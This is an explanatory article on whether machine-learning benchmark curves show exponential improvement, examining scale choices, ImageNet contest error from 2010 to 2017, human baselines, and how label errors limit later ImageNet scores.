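# Historical benchmark curves in machine learning: what ImageNet error, MMLU scores and language-model loss show about sustained exponential improvement

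## What does it mean to say that a benchmark improves exponentially?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark's state-of-the-art curve shows the best score reported up to each date. Much of the public argument about how fast AI is improving rests on these curves, and people who cite them often call them exponential.

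Three long records come up repeatedly. The first comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each year from 2010 to 2017, research teams competed to write programs that could name what was in each picture, and the usual measure is the percentage of pictures the best program got wrong. The second is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers dozens of school, university and professional subjects. The third is pretraining loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its pretraining loss is the average penalty for those predictions, so a lower loss is better.

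Forecasters cite these records because each one tracks many systems on the same measure over several years, and nobody has a direct measure of general ability. The AI Index (2019), a statistical report on the field, presented ImageNet accuracy as a proxy for broader progress in image recognition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the rise in MMLU scores and the regular fall in loss among the trends that forecasters extrapolate. They consider it a strength that such trends rest on observable data, but warn that the link between these measures and general intelligence is unclear.

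### Exponentials, power laws and S-curves

A quantity follows an exponential trend when it changes by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 is exponential growth, and 80, 40, 20, 10 is exponential decay. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, both are straight lines. Exponential change can be slow, as in a savings account that earns 1% interest.

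In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. If a system's error *E* follows a power law in the computation *C* used to train it (called "compute"), then *E* = *A* × *C*^(−α), where *A* and α are constants. With α = 0.5, quadrupling the compute halves the error, and halving the error again requires quadrupling the compute again.

People confuse a power law in compute with exponential improvement over time because the first can produce the second. If error follows a power law with exponent α and developers multiply compute by a factor *g* every year, error changes by the factor *g*^(−α) every year, which is exponential decay. For example, a laboratory that quadruples its compute annually, with α = 0.5, will see its error halve annually. If the laboratory stops increasing its compute, the halving stops too, even though the power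 law still holds. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step to conclude that error, which typically falls as a power law in compute, falls exponentially in time for as long as compute grows exponentially.

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out nearly exponential, passes an inflection point halfway up and flattens towards a limit. If a score follows a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 100%, its log-odds rise in a straight line, so the natural way to spot such a curve is to plot the log-odds. The log-odds of a success rate *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a paper on predicting scores on benchmarks that nobody has run, includes this transformation among its candidates because it spreads out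 scores that crowd together near 0 and 100. Perfect scores have to be adjusted slightly first, since their log-odds are infinite.

Benchmark scores can rarely span the full range from 0% to 100%. A benchmark's ceiling, the highest score it permits in practice, can be below 100% because some official answers are wrong or ambiguous. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) makes this point and also notes that the floor can be above 0%, since random guessing scores 50% on a test with two equally common answers.

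### One set of scores, several shapes

Take an invented test on which the best accuracy in four successive years is 60, 80, 90 and 95%.

| Year | Accuracy | Gain in points | Error | Items per mistake | Log-odds | Rise in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | | 40% | 2.5 | 0.41 | |
| 2 | 80% | 20 | 20% | 5 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 90% | 10 | 10% | 10 | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 95% | 5 | 5% | 20 | 2.94 | 0.75 |

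The columns describe the same systems, but progress looks different in each. Accuracy seems to be levelling off, since each year's gain is half the last. Error decays exponentially, and the number of items the system gets through per mistake doubles every year. A company that pays a person to fix each mistake would care about that number. The log-odds show a mild slowdown. If the error went on halving, their yearly rise would settle at ln 2, or about 0.69, because the odds and the number of items per mistake are nearly the same once mistakes are rare.

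It is also hard to tell from so few points which kind of curve produced them. A logistic curve that starts at 60% and ends at 95% passes through 77.8% and 89.1% on the way, while halving the error each year gives 80% and 90%. If the test had 100 questions, chance alone would move a score of 80% by about four points either way. The two curves diverge outside the four years. Extending the halving pattern backwards gives an error of 80% the year before the record starts and an impossible 160% the year before that, so the pattern can only describe a later stretch of the record.

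Real benchmark series are short. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) collected 1,552 improvements on the previous best result across 435 benchmarks and put the scores on the log-odds scale. Improvements shrank as records accumulated, but the benchmark with the most improvements had only 13, and they could not establish whether the size of the improvements decays exponentially or as a power law.

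The choice of scale also changes how big a breakthrough looks. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured the jump in years of progress at the earlier pace, and got three years using the raw error rate, four using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal (one divided by the error). The earlier pace came from only two years of contests, so none of the three figures is very reliable, but they differ only because of the choice of scale. AI Impacts prefers the logarithm or the reciprocal, reasonably, because cutting the error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

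That argument favours a scale based on ratios, but ratios depend on where the ceiling is. Suppose 3% of the items on the invented test have wrong official answers, so the highest legitimate score is 97%. The distance left to the ceiling is then 37, 17, 7 and 2 points, which shrinks by a factor of 2.2, then 2.4, then 3.5. Improvement that looked steadily exponential now looks faster than exponential. Halving the raw error again, to 2.5%, would require a score above the ceiling.

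The mix of items also matters. If the test gains an equal number of problems that no current system can solve, the same four systems score 30, 40, 45 and 47.5%. Their error falls only from 70% to 52.5% and never halves. Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks, and that the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. Such a benchmark can still rank systems roughly, but Lizka would not read slopes or turning points off it, or extend its trend line. This is stricter than most forecasters would accept, and it may be too strict for a record such as ImageNet error, where the items stay the same throughout and a mistake has a plain meaning. Even so, treating any one of the columns above as the true shape of progress requires a reason for preferring it.

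### Constantin's change of mind

Sarah Constantin's blog post *Performance Trends in AI* (January 2017) surveyed progress in games, image recognition, speech, translation and language. Constantin saw a dramatic improvement on ImageNet in 2012, but wrote that gains in image recognition since then "seem to be flattening out" as programs reached human accuracy, and suggested that the problem might be nearly solved. Eckersley and Nasser merged the post's data into their own collection in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a project of the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

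After readers objected, Constantin retracted the claim, first in a note at the top of the post and then in a follow-up the next month. She argued that accuracy cannot pass 100%, so a plot of it has to flatten as systems approach perfection, however quickly they improve. She therefore plotted the negative logarithm of the error rate, which turns an exponentially decaying error into a rising straight line. For the invented test, the values are 0.92, 1.61, 2.30 and 3.00, an increase of about 0.69 each year. On this scale, ImageNet progress from 2010 to 2016 looked roughly straight, apart from the jump in 2012. Some of the six other image benchmarks for which she found data also looked roughly straight.

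The second reading is better than the first because the accuracy plot would have flattened whether progress was fast or slow, so she couldn't judge speed from the flattening. The logarithmic plot could have been straight or curved, and it curved for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In her figures, the best error on MNIST was 0.7 to 0.8% in 1998, 0.4% within five years and 0.21% within twenty. The second halving took about three times as long as the first, which is a slowdown on any of these scales. The slowdown could as easily reflect a ceiling in the test as a limit in the methods, and the curve alone can't show which.

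Constantin took the straight line, together with the steady growth in computing power, as a sign that each doubling of resources produced about the same improvement, and she expected more of the same to keep working "at least for a while". She also expected no upward bend because, in her view, the algorithms were not getting more out of each added processor. These claims are about how much improvement added resources produce, and a plot of error against calendar time is only indirect evidence for them.

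### Four claims in one phrase

People who talk about exponential progress often move from a curve over time to a claim about its causes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) begins with "exponential growth across multiple dimensions", including investment, research and technical performance, and projects that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than the language model GPT-4 by 2030. A passage like that can contain at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

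One meaning is that error decays exponentially, with the share of wrong answers on a test falling by the same factor each year. Constantin saw this pattern in the ImageNet plot. It applies to one set of test items and can last only until accuracy on them reaches its ceiling.

Exponential improvement can also mean that the computation needed to reach a fixed score falls exponentially. This happens as researchers find better methods and better data, and the field calls it algorithmic progress. It could continue for years on a test where the best score has stopped improving, and a plot of best scores would not show it.

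People may also mean that the inputs grow exponentially, which is the easiest of the four meanings to document. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for the leading language models at a factor of five a year, a doubling every 5.2 months. For notable models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI gives a factor of 4.4 a year and attributes most of it to higher spending. These are growth rates for budgets and hardware, and they don't by themselves show how much results improved.

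Fogelson and colleagues write the growth of "effective compute" as the product of three yearly factors, one each for spending, hardware performance per dollar, and algorithms and data. A developer with a flat budget still benefits from the last two if those improvements spread. A steady fall in error could therefore come mostly from new ideas or mostly from higher spending.

The strongest claim is that ability itself grows exponentially on some open-ended measure. Exponential growth in inputs doesn't imply this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that exponential growth in effective compute may bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, "or anything in-between". Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since models trained to reason at length arrived, while inputs have grown fivefold each year.

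### Why a percentage cannot settle it

A score with a maximum of 100% cannot show exponential growth in ability. On the invented test, accuracy rose from 60 to 80%, a factor of 4/3, and another year at the same factor would give 107%. A low score can double for a few years, say from 5 to 10 to 20 to 40%, but a logistic curve looks much the same at that stage. The doubling also has to end before the score reaches 100%.

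In 2026, Mollick's *The Shape of the Thing* offered four tests with percentage scores as examples of exponential improvement, with the proviso that it lasts only until systems reach the top possible score. A Substack reply, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, extrapolated one of the fitted curves, which tracked how often AI matched or beat human experts on professional tasks. The curve stood at 87% on 5 March and doubled every 237 days, so it would pass 100% around 21 April. The reply is right that an exponential is the wrong curve for such data, but it goes too far in treating the better-fitting logistic curve as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly.

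A rising percentage score is not evidence that ability is growing exponentially, nor is a flattening one evidence that it isn't. Games give a simple example. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players, a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and doubles its strength every year. Its win rate starts at 50% and rises to 67, 80, 89 and 94% over the next four years. The win rate follows a logistic curve and flattens, even though the program's strength keeps growing exponentially.

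It is harder to say whether strength in this sense should count as ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, points out that a program that beats another at coding problems 999 times in 1,000 is not obviously a thousand times better at coding. A claim that something grows by a constant factor requires a scale with equal units and a true zero. Celsius has no true zero, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Capability indexes have the same problem. Epoch AI's index once gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and, after a change of scale, now gives it 150. Ratios between such scores are meaningless, so a claim that the index had doubled would be too.

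Some measures have a true zero and no upper limit, and a percentage is easy to convert into one. Fogelson and colleagues consider a task made of *n* independent steps, each of which fails with probability ε. The longest task that a system completes half the time has *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − ε) steps, or roughly 0.69/ε when ε is small. If the errors on the invented test are errors per step, that length grows from 1.4 steps to 3.1, 6.6 and 13.5, roughly doubling each year. The evaluation group METR uses an open-ended measure of this general kind, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that it doubles about every 196 days, though Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fit an S-curve to METR's data and dispute the exponential.

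## How fast did ImageNet error fall between 2010 and 2017?

The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, a factor of about 12.5. On average it halved about every 1.7 years, but the pace varied a good deal, and the test itself changed in the first two years.

### How the contest worked

The record people cite comes from image classification, one of the contest's several tasks. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the setup in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The organisers chose 1,000 categories, none of which contained another, and gave every team about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training. Teams could check their progress on a further 50,000 photographs, the validation set. They then submitted their programs' guesses for a separate test set, without seeing its labels, and the organisers scored them. The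 test set had 150,000 photographs in 2010 and 100,000 after that.

Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses matched the official label. The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph had only one label, even if it showed several things. Labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a program with only one guess could correctly name the apple and still be marked wrong.

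At first the organisers also calculated top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, and a third measure that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 they used only top-5 error.

Top-1 and top-5 error can rank networks in the same order but show different rates of improvement. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), the paper behind the last winning entry, compares single networks on the validation set. ResNet-152, a design from 2015, had a top-1 error of 23.0% and a top-5 error of 6.7%. SENet-154, which the 2017 winners built for their entry, had 18.7% and 4.5%. Top-5 error therefore fell by a third, and top-1 error by less than a fifth. The famous ImageNet curve uses top-5 error, and a curve of top-1 error would show a considerably slower proportional decline.

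The test categories also changed for 2011 and 2012, so only the results from 2012 onwards come from one fixed test. For 2011 the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", that have no clear outline in a picture. For 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog, to see whether programs could make finer distinctions. The categories then stayed the same, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the organisers' slides for the final contest, still gives the 2012 total of 1,431,167 images.

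### The winners

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Fall from the year before | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | Hand-designed image features and a linear classifier |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | 25.8% | 9% | Compressed summaries of hand-designed features and linear classifiers |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% | Deep convolutional network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% | Average of several large convolutional networks |
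| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 43% | Deeper and wider convolutional networks |
| 2015 | Microsoft Research (ResNet) | 3.57% | 46% | Residual networks of up to 152 layers |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% | Weighted combination of existing designs |
| 2017 | WMW (SENet) | 2.25% | 25% | Networks with squeeze-and-excitation blocks |

The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. First, rules written by engineers turned a photograph into a list of features, such as the directions of edges in each small patch. A classifier then learned which features went with which category. AlexNet, which a University of Toronto team entered in 2012 under the name SuperVision, learned the features as well, directly from the colour values of the pixels. It was a convolutional network, so it slid the same small learned filters across the whole picture. It had 60 million adjustable parameters and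 was trained on graphics processors. The 2012 runner-up used the older approach and had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. By 2013 the vast majority of teams had switched to convolutional networks.

Writers quote AlexNet's error as both 16.4% and 15.3%, and both figures are correct. The Toronto team's best entry trained only on the contest's images had an error of 16.4%, while its entries that also trained on images from a larger ImageNet release reached 15.3%. The team's paper gives 15.3% as its winning result. Russakovsky and colleagues use 16.4% when they compare years, so that every winner has had the same kind of training data. AI Impacts used 16.4% in its analysis of AlexNet's effect on the trend, but 15.3% in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

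Much of the progress after 2012 came from adding layers, but extra layers did not always help. Early in 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, found that a 30-layer network had a higher error rate than a 14-layer one (16.6% against 13.3%). They suspected that they were adding depth in the wrong way. By the end of the year, the same four researchers had developed residual networks, in which each block of layers learns a correction to its input instead of a whole new representation. A block that cannot improve on its input can then pass it on nearly unchanged. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that these networks kept gaining accuracy from extra layers and that an ensemble of them won the 2015 contest.

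Most of the later winners used an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. The 2016 winner did little more than combine existing networks. ImageNet's results page for that year describes four families of network, each weighted by its accuracy. Two other teams came within 0.06 percentage points of its error. The best single-network entry listed on the page had an error of 3.61%, about the same as the previous year's winning ensemble. The curve of winning errors therefore shows what teams could achieve by running many networks on every picture, and any one practical program had a higher error.

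### Fitting a line

To test for exponential decay, take the natural logarithm of each winning error and fit a straight line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the points. With error in percent, the line is

ln(error) ≈ 3.52 − 0.40 × (year − 2010).

The slope of −0.40 means that error is multiplied by e^(−0.40), or 0.67, each year and halves about every 1.7 years (ln 2/0.40). The line accounts for 98% of the variation in log error. Leaving out 2010 and 2011, when the categories were different, changes the slope only to −0.42, and using 15.3% for AlexNet hardly changes it.

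Breaking the record into shorter stretches gives quite different rates.

| Period | Yearly fall in ln(error) | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010–2012 | 0.27 | 2.6 years |
| 2012–2015 | 0.51 | 1.4 years |
| 2015–2017 | 0.23 | 3.0 years |

The test set was so large that chance doesn't explain these differences. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by rescoring the entries on repeated random samples of the test images. For GoogLeNet, 99.9% of the scores fell between 6.40% and 6.92%. The fitted line gives 4.6% for 2015, a full percentage point above the actual result, so the winner was well ahead of the trend. The differences came from the research. In 2015 a team found a way to train much deeper networks, and in 2016 the winner combined existing designs.

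A lack of entrants does not explain the slowdown either, since more entries were producing less improvement. Park and colleagues count 15 entries in 2011, 123 in 2014, 157 in 2015 and a peak of 172 in 2016, the year with the smallest improvement since 2011. Entries are a poor measure of effort, though, because one team can submit several versions of the same system. The results after 2017 bear on whether the methods or the test's remaining errors were responsible for the slowdown.

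### What eight points can establish

The eight data points are enough to show that error did not fall by the same number of percentage points each year. The best straight line through the raw error rates drops about four percentage points a year and reaches an impossible −1.9% in 2017. The improvement was clearly large, and it clearly continued after the switch to neural networks.

But we can't distinguish exponential decay from a logistic curve with these eight points, just as we couldn't with the four years of the invented test. A straight line through the log-odds of the same results also accounts for 98% of the variation.

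The average pace is also less certain than the good fit suggests. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.46 for the yearly fall in the logarithm, but it assumes that each year's distance from the line is independent of the year before. In fact, each year's teams started from the previous winners' methods. It may be better to treat the seven yearly falls as the data. They range from 0.09 to 0.62 and average 0.36, with a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 0.54, which corresponds to a halving time of 1.3 to 3.9 years. Seven numbers are too few to estimate more precisely the pace the field would have kept up in other circumstances.

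The choice of starting year would also have affected forecasts. At the end of 2015, a line through all six results so far would have given a 2017 error of 1.8%. Continuing the pace since AlexNet from the 2015 result would have given 1.3%. The actual figure was 2.25%, so the second forecast was worse, even though it seems more reasonable because it uses only neural networks and a fixed test.

### Did AlexNet break the trend?

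AI Impacts estimated the size of AlexNet's jump at three, four or six years of progress, depending on the scale, and the table gives the same figures. The best error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011 and by 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012, which is 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. One year of progress was expected anyway, so the jump was about three years. On a logarithmic scale, the fall in 2012 was 5.1 times the fall in 2011, so the jump was about four years. On a reciprocal scale, the ratio was 6.7 and the jump about six years. AI Impacts was looking for technologies that had jumped at least ten years ahead of their trend, and AlexNet falls short on all three measures.

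AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the two-year curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous", and small changes to the 2011 result would greatly change the size of AlexNet's jump. If the 2011 winner had an error of 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the jump on the logarithmic scale would be more than ten years, enough to pass the threshold. An error of 24.6% would have cut it to two years. The second-best team in 2011 had an error of 31.0%, so without the Xerox team's entry, error would have risen between 2010 and 2011. Nearly a third of the categories also changed between the two contests, so it is hard to know how much of the 2.4-point fall in error was progress.

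AlexNet cut the winning error by 36% in 2012, but the winners of 2014 and 2015 cut it by 43% and 46%. AlexNet's 16.4% error was also slightly worse than the 15.1% expected from the trend line through all eight years. In hindsight, AlexNet looks more like the start of three fast years than a single leap. It was still important, since the runner-up's score suggests that the older methods had stopped improving, and the next winners all built on convolutional networks.

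### The human figure of 5.1%

Many accounts of the ImageNet contest say that machines overtook people in 2015, a comparison that uses one person's top-5 error of 5.1% as the human figure. To measure human error, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the researchers relied on two people who had practised.

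The first annotator, Andrej Karpathy, who co-wrote the paper, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute. His error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list.

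Karpathy's 5.1% error was measured on 1,500 images, so its 95% margin of error is about 1.1 points either way. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He and colleagues reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below 5.1%, but the difference was well inside that margin. Their residual networks reached 3.57% by the end of 2015, which was clearly outside it. It is therefore fair to say that machines overtook this particular annotator in 2015, provided the claim is based on the residual networks' result.

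Other human baselines give different dates for when machines overtook people. AI Impacts had five people try the task without training, and their errors ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. AlexNet beat that median in 2012. The 2013 winner, at 11.7%, had a slightly lower error than the second of the two trained annotators. Russakovsky and colleagues also took 204 images that both annotators had labelled and counted an image as correct if either person got it right. This gave a combined error of 2.4%, which no contest winner matched until 2017. That comparison slightly favours the humans, because the 204 images were easier than average. GoogLeNet's error was 4.9% on them and 6.7% on the full test set.

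People and programs also failed on different pictures. Fine distinctions between similar categories, such as breeds of dog, accounted for 37% of Karpathy's errors but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. Another 24% of Karpathy's errors came from not realising that a category existed. Small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand, accounted for 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and none of Karpathy's. GoogLeNet also did badly on drawings, toys and photographs with colour filters. A program could therefore get below Karpathy's 5.1% error rate by being very good at dog breeds while still missing objects that people recognise easily.

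He and colleagues, the first to report an error rate below 5.1%, wrote in the same paper that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" at recognising objects in general. Their program was right on every test image in 113 of the categories, but it missed 49% of the letter openers and 36% of the restaurants. They added that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases that people find trivial.

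## Why did ImageNet progress flatten after 2017?

Top-1 error on ImageNet, the share of pictures for which a program's first guess is wrong, kept falling at about its old pace for four years after the last contest in 2017. It levelled off around 2021 at just over 9%, and later results have mostly been no better. The labels are probably the main reason, since most of the remaining errors are on pictures whose labels are wrong, incomplete or disputed. Better methods were also bringing smaller gains by then, and many researchers later turned to other tests.

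### What changed when the contest ended

The labels of the contest's test set are not public (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*), so researchers score their models on the 50,000 images of the validation set, whose labels are public. This lets them adjust a model until it does well on those particular images. Some of the images also appear in the training set. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports 797 exact copies, but removing them and retraining lowered a large network's accuracy only from 89.5% to 89.4%.

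The usual measure changed from top-5 to top-1 error, probably because top-5 error had little room left to fall. The 2017 winner already had a top-5 error close to 2%. Papers with Code, a website that became the best-known record of top results, ranked ImageNet models by top-1 accuracy, according to a review by Byerly et al.

Researchers also began to train on far more than the contest's 1.2 million pictures. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), networks first learned to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion Instagram pictures and then learned the ImageNet categories. According to figures in Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), *Are we done with ImageNet?*, one network design had a top-1 error of 20.8% when trained on the contest's pictures alone and 17.4% when also trained on Instagram pictures.

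### The record since 2017

The table shows the scores of single networks on the validation set. The scores come from the models' papers and from OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a dated list of published results. The last column extends the line fitted to the contest winners of 2010 to 2017.

| Date | Model | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Top-5 error on the old trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
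| 2017 | SENet-154 | 18.7% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| June 2019 | FixResNeXt-101 | 13.6% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| November 2019 | Noisy Student (EfficientNet-L2) | 11.6% | | 0.9% |
| December 2019 | BiT-L | 12.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| June 2021 | ViT-G/14 | 9.6% | | 0.4% |
| November 2021 | Florence | 10.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| May 2022 | CoCa | 9.0% | | 0.3% |
| February 2023 | BASIC, trained with Lion | 8.9% | | 0.2% |

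If the old trend had continued, top-5 error would have fallen to about 0.3% in 2022 and 0.08% in 2025. The lowest error in the table is 0.98%, for the general-purpose vision model described in *Florence* (2021), which is more than twice the trend's value for that year. Few papers have reported top-5 error since.

Whether top-5 progress slowed between 2017 and 2021 depends on which 2017 result is the starting point. Error halved only about every three and a half years when measured from the 2017 contest winner, which combined several networks, but about every two years when measured from SENet-154, a single network like the later ones. The second rate is close to the contest's average of 1.7 years. The second comparison is fairer because it compares single networks on the same images, though the later ones had outside training data.

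Top-1 error gives a clearer date for the slowdown. It halved about every four years between AlexNet in 2012 and SENet-154 in 2017, and it halved again by June 2021. At its rate of decline from then until February 2023, another halving would take about 16 years. *CoCa* (2022) raised the best accuracy to 91.0%, and *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the Lion training method, added 0.1 points. The slowdown may have started a little before mid-2021. OpenCodePapers lists an accuracy of 90.2% for the Meta Pseudo Labels method under March 2020, but that seems to be when the paper first appeared, not when it reported that accuracy. In June 2020, Beyer and colleagues still put the error of the best models at about 11%.

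More recent papers claim records only under narrower rules. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% accuracy, the best result for linear probing, in which researchers freeze a trained network and fit only a simple final layer to ImageNet. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a network trained on the contest's pictures alone, compared with 85.4 to 85.5% for earlier comparable networks. That is still below the 86.7% that OpenCodePapers lists for October 2022 for MOAT-3, a hybrid design that also used only the contest's pictures. Top-1 error therefore fell from 18.7% to about 13% without outside pictures, and the further fall to 9% depended on them.

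### How many labels are wrong?

ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of each category and asked people whether the object was there. They did not ask people to compare categories, so a school bus could pass as a "passenger car". Limiting each picture to one label caused further problems, and some categories are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". In *Bugs in the Data* (2022), ecologists and machine-learning researchers examined the 269 wild-animal categories and judged 11.5% of them unclear and 11.9% overlapping.

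Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set to see how much these faults mattered. Six networks proposed labels for each picture. If all of them agreed with the official label, the researchers kept it. They showed the other 24,889 pictures to five people each, with up to eight candidate labels, and asked which objects were present. A statistical model then combined the answers, giving more weight to reliable raters. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and the researchers dropped the remaining pictures.

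Under the new labels, called ReaL, a network's first guess counts as correct if it matches any valid label for the image. The official labels scored 90.0% on this test, slightly below the best network of the time at 90.6%. As networks improved, gains on the official labels also carried over less to the new ones. Each extra point of official accuracy was associated with 0.86 extra points on the new labels among the weaker half of the networks, and 0.51 among the stronger half.

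Northcutt and colleagues looked for outright mistakes in the labels. Their software compared the official labels with a network's predictions and flagged 5,440 pictures, each of which five crowd workers then reviewed. For 2,916 pictures, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three of the five agreed with the official label. This is a lower bound, because nobody checked the pictures the software did not flag.

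A fuller audit found roughly twice that figure. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators check the whole validation set, with suggestions from computer models. The annotators judged about 12% of the official labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They also found that 33.3% of pictures show objects from more than one category. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 categories and leaves out most wildlife, estimates that about 5% of pictures show nothing from any category. The 12% is also an estimate, because the annotators in the full audit were not wildlife experts and the models' suggestions may have swayed them.

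If the audit is roughly right, a program with flawless vision would score below today's best networks. By its count, the official label is valid for 43,964 of the 50,000 pictures, so a program that never misidentified anything, and always happened to name the object in the official label, would score 87.9%, while CoCa scored 91.0%. To score that high, a network must also match many of the wrong labels, which it can learn to do because the training pictures came from the same process. Beyer and colleagues had already found signs of this. In the "desktop computer" category, choosing at random among the valid labels would match the official one 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time.

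The old trend was therefore heading for an error rate that was almost impossible to reach. A top-5 error of 0.3% means missing only 150 of the 50,000 pictures, but about 6,000 of the pictures are mislabelled. Having five guesses makes it easier for a program to include the incorrect label, especially if that label names a similar animal, but the program would still have to reproduce nearly all of the labellers' mistakes.

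### How much error remains after correction?

The answer depends heavily on who corrects the labels. On the ReaL labels, the best networks still have an error of about 9% and have hardly improved. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) report in *Scaling Vision Transformers* that their ViT-G/14 beat an earlier network, ViT-H/14, by 1.9 points on the official labels but by only 0.1 on ReaL. They took this as a sign that the task was close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer be used to distinguish the best models. But the people who rated pictures for ReaL were not experts, so mistakes in the new labels may also limit the scores.

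Vasudevan and colleagues got a much lower figure by having experts review individual mistakes. They took 20,000 validation pictures for which an earlier panel had listed the valid labels, and tested a network with an official top-1 error of 10.5%. It made 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers judged that in 298 of these cases the network was right, the picture was unclear or the label was at fault. That left an error of 2.1%. A second model, Greedy Soups, had an official error of 9.1% and a corrected error of 1.4%. The best human labeller had an error of 2.6% on a sample of 1,000 pictures.

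On the official labels, Greedy Soups' error was only 13% lower than the first network's, but after correction Greedy Soups made a third fewer mistakes (249 against 378). The reviewers classed about 36% of the 249 as major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who knows the categories, so the model made such a mistake on about 0.4% of the pictures. These error rates are probably too low, because the panel reviewed only apparent mistakes and so missed any case where a network's answer matched a wrong label.

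In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) used software to sort the errors of 962 networks by type. As accuracy rises, severe failures make up a smaller share of the errors, and the effect is stronger for networks trained on more images. Top-1 error therefore understates progress across a wide range of designs, not just in the two models the panel reviewed.

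Recent networks look worse in the 2026 audit, for which Volkov and colleagues set aside the pictures that show no valid category and rescored several models on the rest. EVA-02, a strong network published in 2024, had an error of 8.7% on the old labels and 8.6% on the new ones. About two thirds of its errors on the new labels fall on the 4,150 pictures where the old and new labels conflict. The network may have learned the mistakes in the old labels, the new labels may be wrong, or the pictures may be hard. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, also got fewer than half of these pictures right, which suggests that learned mistakes don't fully explain the errors.

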